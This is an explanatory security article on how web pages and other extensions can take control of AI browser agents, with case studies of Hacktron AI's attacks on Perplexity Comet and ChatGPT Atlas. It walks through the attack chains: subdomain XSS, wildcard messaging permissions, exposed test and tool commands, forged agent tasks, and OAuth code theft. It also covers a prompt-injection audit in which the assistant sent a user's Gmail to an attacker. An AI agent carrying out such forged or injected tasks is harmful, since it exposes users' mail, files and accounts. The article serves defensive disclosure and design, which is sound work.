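# Browser Extensions and AI Assistants: How Web Pages and Other Extensions Can Take Control of an Agent

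## How web pages and extensions talk to each other

A browser extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker or password manager, that a user adds to a web browser to give it new functions. In 2025, large AI companies began to offer assistants that work inside the browser, some as extensions and some as browsers with the assistant built in. These assistants are agents, which means an AI model chooses a series of steps towards a goal and the software carries them out. They can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in accounts where the user has already signed in.

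The best-known attack on such an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, in the hope that it follows them. An attacker can also use the browser's messaging system. A company usually wants its website to be able to open its assistant or give it a task, so the assistant listens for messages from web pages. If an attacker manages to send one of those messages, the agent receives an instruction that looks like it came from the user. How this can happen depends on a few browser mechanisms, most of them much older than AI assistants.

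### Origins and cross-site scripting

A browser can have many sites open at once, and the user may have an account on each. The same-origin policy stops a recipe site from reading the webmail in the next tab. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web page. In `https://example.com/help`, the scheme is `https`, the host is `example.com`, and the port is 443, the default for `https`. Scripts on a page can read data from other pages of the same origin, but the browser blocks them from reading data from pages of other origins.

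Two URLs have the same origin only if their scheme, host and port all match. `https://example.com` and `https://forum.example.com` are separate origins, even though one company runs both. Companies benefit from this separation because they tend to put riskier things on subdomains, such as a forum full of strangers' posts or a tool from an outside supplier.

The same-origin policy controls a script's access based on the origin of the page it runs in, regardless of who wrote the script. If a shop's page loads an analytics script from another firm's server, that script runs with the shop's origin and can read whatever the shop's own code can read.

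Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, as if it belonged to someone else's site. If a forum copies each post into its pages as raw HTML, an attacker can write a post that contains a script, and every reader's browser will run it as the forum's own code. The script can then read what the reader sees on the forum and act there in the reader's name. A site can prevent this by displaying text from outside sources as plain text. *Message passing*, a guide for extension authors on Google's Chrome for Developers site, gives the same advice for data that arrives in a message. It recommends inserting the data with a method that displays plain text and avoiding methods that interpret it as HTML or run it as code.

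Ordinary cross-site scripting (XSS) lets an attacker run scripts in one origin. Universal XSS is a flaw in a browser or extension that gives an attacker similar power over any site. Extensions can have such flaws because the browser lets them do things across origins that web pages can't.

### The parts of an extension

Every extension has a manifest, the file that declares its permissions, its scripts, and which web pages and other extensions may contact it. Most of the privileged work happens in a background service worker, a script that the browser starts when needed and runs without a visible page. An extension may also have its own pages, such as the side panel, a strip beside the web page where an assistant typically shows its chat.

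A content script is extension code that runs inside a web page. By default, it runs in an isolated world, where it shares the page's contents with the site's JavaScript but keeps its own variables and functions separate from the site's. Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts* gives the example of a page and an extension that both define a variable named `greeting` and attach an action to the same button. Clicking the button displays both greetings, one after the other, because neither script can overwrite the other's variable.

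An extension can instead place a script in the main world, where the page's own JavaScript runs. There the script can call or replace the page's functions, and it can use any function that the browser offers to the page. However, it loses direct contact with its own extension. According to Extension.js, a toolkit for building extensions, a main-world script has no extension functions of its own and needs a partner script in the isolated world to reach them.

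API permissions, one of two kinds of extension permission, unlock particular browser functions. Chrome for Developers lists each one with any warning the user sees. The `tabs` permission produces "Read your browsing history". The `nativeMessaging` permission, which connects an extension to programs on the computer, produces "Communicate with cooperating native applications". The `sidePanel` and `scripting` permissions produce no warnings of their own.

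A host permission lets an extension read or change pages at the addresses the permission names. With one, an extension can inject scripts into those pages at runtime, watch their network requests and read their cookies, the small records that keep a user signed in. An extension with no host permissions can still reach nearly every page the user opens, because some kinds of access don't require them. Chrome for Developers explains that content scripts declared in advance in the manifest need no host permission, since they carry their own address list. The `debugger` permission doesn't need one either. It gives an extension roughly the powers of Chrome's developer tools, and one of its warnings is "Read and change all your data on all websites".

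### The channels

`window.postMessage` lets a page send data to another window or to a frame, which is a page embedded inside another page. It is a deliberate exception to the same-origin policy. The sender should specify which origin can receive the data, and the receiving code must check the sender's origin, which the browser attaches to the message. Without this check, any site that can get a reference to the window can send it commands.

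Extensions often use `window.postMessage` to receive messages from a page. The page posts a message to itself, and a content script in the page picks it up and forwards it to the extension's service worker. The sample code in Google's content-script guide accepts only messages that come from the same window. This check blocks messages from other frames and tabs, but not from other scripts in the same page, such as an advertisement's script or one injected through XSS, because they post from the same window as the site's own code.

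For this reason, Chrome for Developers tells extension authors to treat content scripts as less trustworthy than the service worker. A malicious page might take over the browser process that runs the content script. Authors should assume that an attacker could have written any message from a content script and limit what those messages can trigger.

In Chrome, a web page can also message an extension directly. The page calls `chrome.runtime.sendMessage` for a single message or `chrome.runtime.connect` for a lasting connection, and identifies the extension by its ID, a string of 32 letters. The ID is public because it appears in the address of the extension's Chrome Web Store page. A message can contain any data that fits the JSON format, up to 64 MiB, which is ample room for a written instruction to an AI model.

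A message handler inside the extension receives the message and acts on it. Chrome delivers outside messages through the events `onMessageExternal` and `onConnectExternal`, and messages from the extension's own parts through `onMessage` and `onConnect`. A reviewer can find the code that handles outside messages by searching for the two external event names, but this search misses the content-script bridge, because its messages arrive as internal ones. An extension can reply to a page through external messaging but cannot start the conversation that way.

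Extensions can use the same two functions to send messages to each other, so one extension can offer a service to others. The receiving extension gets these messages through the same external events.

### Who may connect

The manifest setting `externally_connectable` lists which web pages and which other extensions may send messages to an extension. Its `matches` field holds address patterns for web pages. Its `ids` field holds the IDs of other extensions, with `"*"` for all of them. (A third field, for an identifier tied to the page's encrypted connection, plays no part here.)

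The defaults are easy to get wrong. According to Chrome for Developers, if the setting is absent, every other extension can connect and no web page can. An extension that omits the setting and listens for external messages is therefore open to every other extension the user installs. Once the setting is present, an empty or missing `ids` field blocks all other extensions, and an empty or missing `matches` field blocks all web pages. Adding the setting to allow one website can therefore break a connection with a partner extension. Developers sometimes fix that with `"ids": ["*"]`, which lets every extension connect again.

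That habit was once common. A participant in an early discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker scanned 57,804 Chrome extensions and found 1,837 that used the setting. Only 114 filled in `ids`, and 75 of those used the asterisk.

A wildcard pattern such as `https://*.example.com/*` admits a domain and all its subdomains. Chrome requires the pattern to name at least a second-level domain, so it rejects `*.com` and `*.co.uk`. It also rejects `*.appspot.com`, a Google hosting domain where unrelated customers each get a subdomain. These rules keep a developer from accidentally admitting many unrelated sites, but a pattern can still admit all of a company's own subdomains, even if there are many and nobody has reviewed them as a whole.

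Google's documentation is inconsistent about the broadest pattern, `<all_urls>`. The messaging guide lists it as a way to allow every domain, but the reference page for the setting lists it as invalid. Flach (2023), a Chromium engineer, reported in *Questions and confusion about URL matching for externally_connectable.matches*, a post to the developers' mailing list, that the pattern worked in testing. Another participant guessed that the Chrome Web Store might reject it although the browser accepts it. If the pattern appears in a manifest, it is safer to assume that it works.

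The check is in the messaging code of Chromium (2012), the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome. When a message comes from outside the extension, the browser first checks whether the sender is another extension or a web page. For another extension, including its isolated content scripts, the browser compares the sender's extension ID with `ids`. For a web page, it compares the address of the frame that sent the message with `matches`. If the comparison fails, the sender gets the same error as if the receiving extension were not installed, so that a website cannot use refusals to find out which extensions a visitor has.

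Firefox extensions can message each other, but MDN's *externally_connectable*, the entry in Mozilla's reference for web developers, states that Firefox doesn't let web pages message extensions directly, whereas Chrome and Safari do. To receive messages from a website, a Firefox extension has to run a content script on that site and use it to relay them. Mozilla's engineers have considered adding direct messaging, with good reason, because an extension that can receive messages without a content script doesn't need permission to read the site. This benefit doesn't establish whether the setting also identifies the sender.

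### What the receiving extension learns

Along with each message, the browser hands the handler a description of the sender. Chrome for Developers' *browser.runtime* lists its fields. The most useful are these:

- `id` is the ID of the sending extension, if the sender is an extension.
- `url` is the address of the page or frame that opened the connection.
- `origin` is that page's or frame's origin, which can differ from what the address suggests, for instance in a blank frame that another page created.
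- `tab` describes the browser tab, and `frameId` is 0 for the main page in a tab and a positive number for an embedded frame.

The browser fills in these fields, so a page cannot supply a false address. But for a message from an embedded frame, the browser gives the frame's own address, not that of the page around it. If an unrelated site embeds a page from `captcha.example.com`, a message from the embedded page carries the CAPTCHA address, and the manifest check uses that address too. A handler that doesn't need messages from embedded frames can refuse any sender whose `frameId` is not 0.

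None of the fields identifies who wrote the code. According to MDN's *runtime.MessageSender*, for example, `url` is the address of the web page for both content scripts and normal page scripts.

A message handler can accept fewer senders than the manifest allows, and sometimes it has to. The messaging guide's sample handler for other extensions accepts messages from only one extension ID. Its sample handler for web pages rejects one unwanted address and accepts every other page the manifest allows. That is fine for a demonstration that opens a link in an editor, but an assistant with access to the user's accounts should list the exact origins it accepts for each command.

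### Five senders and two patterns

Take a made-up assistant from a company at `example.com`. Its manifest fills in `matches` and leaves out `ids`, so no other extension may contact it as an extension. The developer is choosing between two patterns. One names the exact host, and the other is a wildcard pattern. (Both end in `/*` because, as a test in the code of Chromium confirms, a pattern with no wildcard in its path matches the home page and nothing deeper.)

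| Sender | Address the browser checks | `https://example.com/*` | `https://*.example.com/*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main site | `https://example.com/` | Passes | Passes |
| Help forum | `https://forum.example.com/` | Refused | Passes |
| CAPTCHA subdomain | `https://captcha.example.com/` | Refused | Passes |
| Unrelated site | `https://unrelated.test/` | Refused | Refused |
| Another extension's main-world script on the main site | `https://example.com/` | Passes | Passes |

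The wildcard undoes the separation that the same-origin policy provided. An XSS flaw in the help forum would otherwise affect only the forum, but the wildcard lets an attacker use that flaw to send messages to the assistant. The assistant is then only as safe as the least secure page on any subdomain. Perplexity's Comet browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome both had wildcards of this kind. Developers can fix the problem with little effort by listing exact hosts.

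The case in the last row can't be fixed this way. The other extension has permission to run code on `example.com`. If its isolated content script tried to contact the assistant, the browser would look up the extension's ID and refuse. But a script it runs in the main world can call the messaging function that Chrome provides to the page. The browser lets that message through because it checks only whether the page's address is approved, not who wrote the script.

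Developers argued about this on Mozilla's bug tracker in *Implement externally_connectable from a website*, the request for Firefox to add the feature. At the outset, rpl asked whether a browser could keep one extension's script from using a channel meant for a website. Some participants thought Chrome already did so, and one reported that only the listed site could get through. Rob Wu, a Mozilla engineer, answered that an extension with host permissions can impersonate the page, either by running code in it or by rewriting the site's responses on their way to the browser. Such an extension can also eavesdrop by replacing the page's messaging function with its own. Participants suggested encrypting the extension's ID or hiding it in obscure code. Wu replied that the other extension can read anything the page can, and that a developer who needs to rule out tampering should run the core functionality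 in a page that belongs to the developer's own extension.

A forged message matters more when the receiving extension can do much more than the sending one. An extension with access only to `example.com` can steal what is on that site. If it can also give commands to an assistant that works on every site, it can reach the user's mail and bank, which the user never gave it access to. For most extensions, though, a developer in the same thread made a fair point that forged messages are a minor worry, because a malicious extension with access to websites can already read passwords as the user types them.

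### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who has no right to that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that any customer could run, and the customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a protected system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

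Hardy found no obvious culprit. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong later, when the compiler received its extra right. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update for every new sensitive file. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own license and the customer who ran it, with no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

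Much the same problem arises with a browser assistant, which holds broad permissions and works in the user's signed-in sessions. A web page that sends it a message has neither those permissions nor access to those sessions. If the handler carries out the request with the assistant's full permissions, the page acts with the user's authority. Hardy's remark about correct code turning wrong also applies. A handler that passes text from a website to a chat window is harmless until somebody connects the chat window to a tool that can click and type. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, predicted that AI agents would multiply confused deputies and recommended capabilities as the remedy. Within an extension, a modest version would let the website open the side panel but leave the user to submit the task there.

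A single request can now do more than it could at Tymshare, where the compiler could overwrite a file. The handler of an ordinary extension can carry out only the few commands its programmer wrote, so a reviewer can list them and judge the worst they could do. An agent's handler may accept a sentence in plain language and leave the model to work out the steps. One accepted message can therefore start an open-ended task across every account where the user has signed in. For example, the agent could search the mail, open a shared document, and copy its contents into a form on another site. The result is agent takeover, in which someone other than the user can give an AI agent tasks that it carries out with the user's access. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because the agent reads one site and types into the next just as the user would.

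## Perplexity Comet: test commands open to every company subdomain

Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, launched a browser called Comet in 2025. Like Chrome, it runs on Chromium, and it comes with Comet Assistant, an agent that can do almost anything in the browser that its user can. In August 2025, researchers at Hacktron AI, a company that makes AI tools for finding security flaws, discovered that a script on a minor Perplexity website could give the assistant commands. Hacktron AI's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025), published that November, describes the attack. (UXSS is short for universal XSS.)

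Most of the assistant's code was in an extension that came with the browser. Users can normally see their extensions in a list and switch them off. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, the browser security company SquareX found two built-in Comet extensions in November 2025 that were missing from the list and that users could not disable.

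### From a logout page to the extension

The extension's manifest allowed messages from `https://*.perplexity.ai/*`, a wildcard that covers every Perplexity subdomain. The Hacktron researcher who read it guessed that it would lead to universal XSS. The team needed only an ordinary XSS flaw on any subdomain.

They made a list of subdomains. One ran the forum software Discourse, so they set their AI tool to search Discourse for an unknown flaw. They also downloaded JavaScript from several other subdomains and scanned it. Before the tool had finished, a researcher called sudi found a flaw on the logout page of `fellowship.perplexity.ai`.

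Logout pages often redirect visitors to another page, and this one took the destination from its own URL without checking what kind of address it was. Browsers accept addresses that contain JavaScript instead of a location, and a page that follows one runs the code in its own origin. An attacker could therefore hide a script in a link to a genuine Perplexity site, and the script would run when someone clicked the link. The fix is to accept only destinations on a short list of the site's own pages.

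The fellowship site's address matched the wildcard, so Comet delivered the script's messages to the extension. Without the extension, the XSS flaw would have affected only that site. Hacktron AI says its team also got into ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, mainly through an XSS flaw on a subdomain.

### Commands that read

The researchers then searched the extension's code for its external message handlers. Several of the commands only rearranged the interface, such as by closing the side panel, which Perplexity calls the sidecar, or moving a conversation into it. An attacker could at most annoy the user with these, but three other commands were far more powerful.

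The first was `RUN_IDLE_TEST`, which, judging by its name, Perplexity's developers had written for testing. The sender supplied a page's address, and the extension used its `debugger` permission to capture the page's full contents. It sent these back to the sender, including the HTML and the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers produce for screen readers.

The same-origin policy didn't stop this because the extension, not the script, read the data from another origin. The extension acted as a confused deputy and passed the result to the script.

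Narrower host permissions might not have helped. *Chrowned by an Extension* (2023) confirms that the debugger function doesn't check them. Perplexity couldn't simply drop the debugger permission either. *Perplexity Comet*, a later study of the browser's internals by the security research group Zenity Labs, found that the agent uses the debugger function to read pages in normal operation.

The test command also accepted `file://` addresses, which point to files on the user's computer. A website can normally read a local file only if the user selects it. With this command, a script on the fellowship site could name a file and receive its contents.

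Automated tests have to drive a program without a person present, so test commands tend to skip the interface, accept simple inputs and return as much information as possible. This makes them useful to attackers as well as developers. They are harmless while only a developer's test page can send them. They are also easy to forget, because no feature depends on them and no user will complain if they stay in. The safest repair is to leave them out of the released version and make the build fail if any remain. A hidden setting that turns them off is weaker, since the code still ships and someone may find a way to turn them back on. Comet's handlers included at least one more command with a test-like name, `TEST_RUN_ACTION`, though Hacktron AI didn't explain what it did.

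The second powerful command, `CALL_TOOL`, appears to have been part of the working product. An AI agent acts through tools, which are functions that the model can ask the software to run. `CALL_TOOL` let an outside sender run some of these functions by name, without involving the model. The sender could open, close and group tabs, read a page's content and take a screenshot of the visible tab.

An attacker could read someone's Gmail with two messages. The first opened Gmail in a new tab, where the user was already signed in, and the second asked for the page's content. The attacker didn't need the password or the cookie that kept the user signed in. Any website can open Gmail in a new tab, but the same-origin policy stops it from reading the page. `CALL_TOOL` bypassed that restriction by giving the attacker the page's content.

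### The command that started a task

The third command, `startAgentFromPerplexity`, started the agent on a task the sender had written. The extension opened a connection to Perplexity's servers and sent them the task. The servers examined the page's contents and replied with the elements to act on, and the extension then clicked them or took other actions.

A reading command is dangerous, but its effects have a limit. It returns information and leaves the user's accounts as they were, and the attacker has to know which pages to ask for. Developers can restrict it by refusing certain addresses or by returning less. (The limit is less reassuring than it sounds. Someone who can read a mailbox can ask another site to reset a password and then read the code that arrives.)

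A command that starts a task can send a message, change a setting or submit a form, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the site works because the model navigates it. These commands are also hard to filter by content. A developer can block `file://` addresses with a simple rule, but no simple rule separates a malicious request to forward an email from a user's request to do the same. The developer therefore has to control who can start a task and whether the user must confirm it.

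The same-origin policy doesn't restrain an agent the way it restrains a script. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how often agents violate the policy by carrying data between origins. They found existing agentic browsers did so frequently, both under attack and in ordinary use. They also built a mechanism that enforces the policy on an agent, and reported that it worked with little slowdown. It might have stopped a hijacked Comet agent from copying an email into another site. It's less clear that it would have stopped the agent from changing a setting within one site, because that need not move data between origins.

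`startAgentFromPerplexity` let an attacker take over the agent without prompt injection. The agent received the attacker's text as its task, so even a model that ignored every instruction on web pages would have carried it out.

According to Zenity Labs, the Comet sidecar where users type their requests is itself a web page, loaded from `www.perplexity.ai`. When a request requires the agent, Perplexity's servers notify the sidecar, which forwards the task to an extension through Chrome's messaging system. Legitimate tasks therefore come from a Perplexity web page, and a task from an attacker's script on another Perplexity page looks much the same unless the extension checks exactly which page sent it.

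There was also little to stop a task after it began. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of AI agents, gave Comet its highest autonomy rating. According to the survey, ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, whereas Comet proceeds on its own once started. The survey found no documented containment measures for Comet beyond defenses against prompt injection. A user who was watching might have noticed the agent at work, but an interface command called `MAKE_TASK_VISIBLE` suggests that tasks could also run without the user seeing them.

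### The demonstration and the patch

In a video, the researchers used the flaw on the fellowship site to read the contents of a Gmail account and change the user's Perplexity username. The username change was harmless, but it shows that an attacker could alter an account as well as read from one.

The attack differs from a classic universal cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in that the attacker did not need to run their own JavaScript inside Gmail. The practical difference for a victim is small, because the attacker could still read other sites and click on things there.

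The team also tried to run code on the computer itself. They tried to use the browser's privileged internal pages, and they tried to install a malicious extension with extensive permissions. Neither attempt worked. The attack could thus read files on the computer, but the researchers found no way to make it run programs. (In November 2025, SquareX reported a different route to running programs, through Comet's MCP interface.)

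Hacktron AI reported the problem on August 19, 2025. Perplexity released a patch within 24 hours, Hacktron confirmed on August 21 that it worked, and Perplexity paid Hacktron $6,000. Zenity Labs found that Comet's extensions update from Perplexity's servers and are not in the Chrome Web Store. Perplexity can therefore send out a fix without waiting for anyone else, which may have helped it respond quickly.

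Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the firm's April 2025 audit. The auditors found four prompt injection techniques and used them to build several attacks. In each one, the user asked the assistant to summarize a malicious page, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The firm's published findings all concern prompt injection, not messages to the extension.

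The auditors' map of the system may help explain this. It had two main zones of trust, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. A page on a Perplexity subdomain doesn't clearly belong to either, because it comes from the company's side but runs on the user's machine, possibly with an attacker's script in it. The auditors did recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and checking what they can access or execute. Applying that advice to the extension's message handlers would probably have revealed a test command that could read local files.

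### Which change would have broken the chain

Fixing the logout page would have stopped this attack, but only until someone found a flaw on another subdomain. Perplexity could have made three broader changes to the extension. The table shows what each change, made alone, would still have let an attacker do.

| Change to the extension | Attacker's script on a minor subdomain | Attacker's script on the main site |
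|---|---|---|
| Accept messages only from `www.perplexity.ai` | Cannot contact the extension | Can read pages and local files, and start tasks |
| Remove the test commands | Can read pages and start tasks | Can read pages and start tasks |
| Let websites only suggest a task, which the user must confirm | Can suggest a task | Can suggest a task |

The narrower pattern would have been the easiest change that broke the attack chain. Both the fellowship site and the forum would have lost access to the extension. The change also looks practical, at least for the later version that Zenity Labs studied, in which the sidecar and the main search page both load from `www.perplexity.ai`.

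Even with a narrower pattern, anyone who could run a script on the main site could still have used all the powerful commands. That could be an attacker exploiting an XSS flaw there, or another extension with permission to change the page. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated the extension attack in September 2026. Their extension inserted code into the Perplexity page that Comet's agent trusts and used that page to control the agent.

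Removing the test commands was worthwhile, but it would not have stopped the attack, because the Gmail attack used `CALL_TOOL` and the agent could have changed the username without any test code.

The August patch might not have protected even local files, because the agent itself could still open them months later. Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* (2026) describes how Zenity's researchers used malicious content, such as a calendar invitation, to make the agent reach files on the computer. According to the timeline in *PerplexedBrowser*, Perplexity issued its first fix in January 2026, and Zenity bypassed it within days. In the version that Zenity Labs later analyzed, the agent refused to open local files or the browser's internal settings pages. If the agent could already open local files in August 2025, an attacker who could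 start a task could have reached them without the test command.

Restricting what the handlers could do would have given the best protection, because it limits the damage from any untrustworthy sender, including one on the main site. The extension could let a website open the sidecar and suggest a task, but wait for the user's approval before starting. It could also refuse to run tools for websites, or share only the tabs the user had chosen. An attacker could still suggest a task and hope the user approved it without reading it.

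This change would have required the most work from Perplexity, since Comet's sidecar is a web page. If the approval button were in the sidecar, a script with control of that page could send the same message as a click on the button. The button would have to be in a window that belongs to the extension or the browser, where no website's script could reach it. It would also add a click to a product meant to save users clicks. Perplexity could limit the extra clicks by asking for approval only when a task involves a signed-in account or a change that is hard to undo, but the extension would then have to recognize those cases reliably.

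### Whether Perplexity narrowed the wildcard

Hacktron AI confirmed that the August patch worked but did not say what Perplexity had changed. The company could have stopped the attack by fixing the logout page, restricting the handlers or narrowing the pattern.

The best later evidence comes from SquareX, whose researchers told Help Net Security in November 2025, three months after the patch, that both built-in extensions they had found could communicate only with "perplexity.ai subdomains". They also warned that an attacker might get in through an XSS flaw on the domain. This suggests that the wildcard was still there but doesn't prove it. The researchers did not quote the manifest, and their description would also fit a short list of exact hosts, because `www.perplexity.ai` is itself a subdomain.

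Later accounts don't show whether Perplexity removed the wildcard in August. Zenity Labs traced the agent's tasks to a page on `www.perplexity.ai`, but many other pages may also be allowed to send messages. The Hacker News identifies the trusted page only as perplexity.ai. Perplexity probably left the wildcard in place and fixed the problem elsewhere, most likely in the handlers or on the logout page.

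## ChatGPT Atlas: browser controls given to a whole domain

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a Mac browser with ChatGPT built in, on October 21, 2025. Like Comet, it ran on Chromium and had an agent that could work in the user's accounts. Mohan Pedhapati and sudi, two of the Hacktron AI researchers behind the Comet attack, tested it next. In *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, they describe how a script on OpenAI's forum could open and close a user's tabs and see the address of every page the user visited.

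In Atlas, OpenAI gave every page on `*.openai.com` and `*.chatgpt.com` a direct connection to the browser's internal controls. Comet had the same weakness, but it came from a wildcard in an extension's manifest.

### Mojo and the browser's own pages

Chromium divides its work among several processes, which are running programs that the operating system keeps apart. A web page runs in a renderer process, which has few permissions and can't open files on the computer. The browser process manages tabs, settings and downloads, and has far more permissions. This division limits the damage if a malicious page takes over its renderer.

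The processes communicate through a messaging system called Mojo. Chromium's *Intro to Mojo & Services* describes its basic part, a message pipe, as a pair of endpoints. A message written at one end joins a queue at the other, and the receiving process runs the matching function. Developers define in advance which messages a connection can carry.

Renderers use Mojo constantly, but the JavaScript in an ordinary web page can't call it. Chromium makes an exception for some of the browser's own pages, such as `chrome://settings`, which are written in HTML and JavaScript but have to make changes that no website should be allowed to make. According to Chromium's *WebUI Explainer*, these pages can't embed frames or other resources from the web, or fetch data from it, because an attacker who controlled one of these pages might escape the renderer's restrictions.

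Atlas made the same exception for OpenAI's websites. Anyone could confirm this by typing `Mojo` into the developer console. The console displayed an object on `chatgpt.com` and `undefined` on an unrelated site.

OpenAI had a practical reason to connect ChatGPT's page to the browser's controls. When the researchers asked the agent to open an address, they saw JavaScript on that page call the browser function that opened it. The forum had no obvious need for that function, but it shared a domain with pages that OpenAI trusted.

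Chromium's developers forbid this kind of design in their own project. *The browser process should not handle messages from web content* tells them to assume that any message from a website is malicious, partly because an encrypted connection can't guarantee where a site's content came from. Using Mojo doesn't satisfy the rule, because the problem is that websites can send the messages at all. The document also forbids giving special functions to an extension that ships with the browser and then letting websites use them, which is roughly what Perplexity did. Companies that build their own browsers from Chromium's code don't have to follow these rules.

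### What the tools could do

The researchers recorded the calls that ChatGPT's page made and extracted a list of ten tools. A page with access to Mojo could use them to:

- open any address in a new tab, or send the current tab to a different address
- close, reorder or pin tabs, or switch between them
- list all open tabs with their addresses
- search the browsing history
- add bookmarks and change the browser's preferences

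A separate function opened links, including links to Atlas's internal pages. Unlike Comet's tools, none of the ten tools returned a page's contents or a screenshot, so an attacker could open the victim's Gmail but couldn't read the messages.

### From the forum to the browser

To use the tools, the researchers needed a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw somewhere on the two domains. Finding one took longer than it had with Comet. Their AI tool did not find one quickly, and the login pages appeared to have no flaws, so they spent several days reading the JavaScript of individual applications. They found a flaw in the chat pages of `forum.openai.com`.

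Those pages listened for messages sent with `window.postMessage`. One kind of message made the page go to a new address, and the listener didn't check who had sent the message or what kind of address it contained. An attacker's site could therefore open the forum in a new window and send it an address containing JavaScript, which then ran as the forum's own code. The logout page in the Comet attack had a similar fault. Either check would have stopped the attack on the forum, but a careful developer would include both, because a trusted sender can also pass on a bad address.

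The listener ran only for signed-in members, and many Atlas users presumably had no forum account. The researchers got around this with a second flaw, login cross-site request forgery, which lets one site sign a visitor's browser in to another site under an account the attacker has chosen. The sign-in links expired quickly, so the researchers generated new ones automatically.

The forced login was dangerous even though it only put the victim in a stranger's account, because Atlas granted Mojo access according to the page's address, which was the same for every member. Once the script was running on the forum, it could call the browser's tools. The victim only had to visit the attacker's site in Atlas.

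According to its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to ask before many important actions and gave users the option to run the agent without access to their signed-in accounts. Neither safeguard would have made a difference to the attack, because the script called the tools without going through the model and used the victim's ordinary browsing session.

### Why page addresses were enough

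A list of open tabs sounds like a privacy problem and not much more. The researchers turned it into a way to take over accounts by using OAuth, the protocol behind most "Sign in with Google" or "Sign in with Facebook" buttons. Services also use OAuth to connect to each other. If a user connects ChatGPT to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the process goes roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT sends the browser to an authorization page on GitHub.
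2. The user approves the connection, and GitHub sends the browser back to ChatGPT with a temporary code in the page's address.
3. ChatGPT's server exchanges the code for an access token, which lets it use the GitHub account.

Anyone who gets the code before the third step may be able to use it instead. The same-origin policy ordinarily hides the address containing the code from other sites, but Atlas's tool for listing tabs returned the full address.

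For their demonstration, the researchers opened GitHub's authorization page for ChatGPT in the victim's browser. Their script on the forum page then requested the list of tabs over and over, pausing for ten milliseconds between requests. When GitHub sent the browser back to ChatGPT, the new address appeared in the list, and the code in it gave the researchers access to the victim's repositories, the collections of files in which programmers keep their projects. The victim needed an active GitHub session. (Someone who had connected the two services before would probably not have had to approve anything.)

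The researchers did not explain how they used the code, but the IETF, which sets many internet standards, describes the usual method in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. The attacker begins a connection from their own account and substitutes the stolen code for the one they receive. The service's server then redeems the code normally and links the attacker's account to the victim's data.

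OAuth only partly protects against this. A code works only once, and the legitimate page normally uses it within moments, but Rosén (2022) showed in *Account hijacking using “dirty dancing” in sign-in OAuth-flows* that an attacker can stop the sign-in before the code is used. Websites attach a random value called `state` to each sign-in and abandon the sign-in if the value that comes back belongs to someone else's session. If the attacker deliberately supplies the wrong value, the website stops and leaves an unused code in the address. The link in the Atlas demonstration contained a fixed `state` value, so the researchers may have used this technique.

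A stronger protection, PKCE, ties each code to a secret held by the software that began the sign-in. The demonstration link didn't use PKCE, which GitHub now strongly recommends. Even PKCE might not have stopped the attack, however. According to the IETF standard, it can fail if the attacker chooses the values in the victim's sign-in request, and in Atlas the attacker's script opened that request.

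Rosén had needed a flaw in each target site that revealed its page addresses, but Atlas revealed them for every site. Pedhapati and sudi report that the technique also works with Reddit and Facebook sign-ins, although they demonstrated only GitHub and did not try to take over a ChatGPT account. Other addresses can also be sensitive, such as password-reset links and private links to shared documents.

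### What the researchers could not do

The team tried to repeat the Comet attack by starting the agent and telling it to send the victim's emails to their server, but they couldn't get this to work. They attributed the failure to Atlas's unusual agent architecture. They controlled the browser's tabs but could not give the agent a task, so this was not agent takeover.

They also failed to achieve universal XSS in the strict sense, which would have meant running their own JavaScript inside other sites. Atlas would not save bookmarks that contained JavaScript, and redirecting an open tab to a JavaScript address didn't work.

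The researchers came closest to running a program on the computer through the function that opened links, because it passed external links to macOS, which can launch programs. But Atlas treated addresses of local files as internal and opened them in a tab, which probably prevented a much worse result. The agent may have failed to start by luck, since the researchers don't describe any defense that OpenAI had built to stop it from starting.

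### Two accounts of the damage

OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas version 1.2025.288.15 and paid the researchers $5,000. Its release notes don't list that version, but a build with a higher number came out on October 28, so the fix probably reached users within a week of the browser's launch. Hacktron published the details on December 2 and called the vulnerability critical.

In June 2026, OpenAI issued a record for the flaw in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists OpenAI's severity score of 6.0 out of 10, or medium. NIST had not added its own score. OpenAI's description mentions access to "browser history information" and the ability to open or close tabs, but not sign-in codes or accounts on other sites.

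The description is accurate but incomplete. The codes were part of the addresses that the browser revealed, but a company's security team could read the description and conclude that an attacker might learn only which sites its employees visit. The attacker might also have been able to copy the company's private code.

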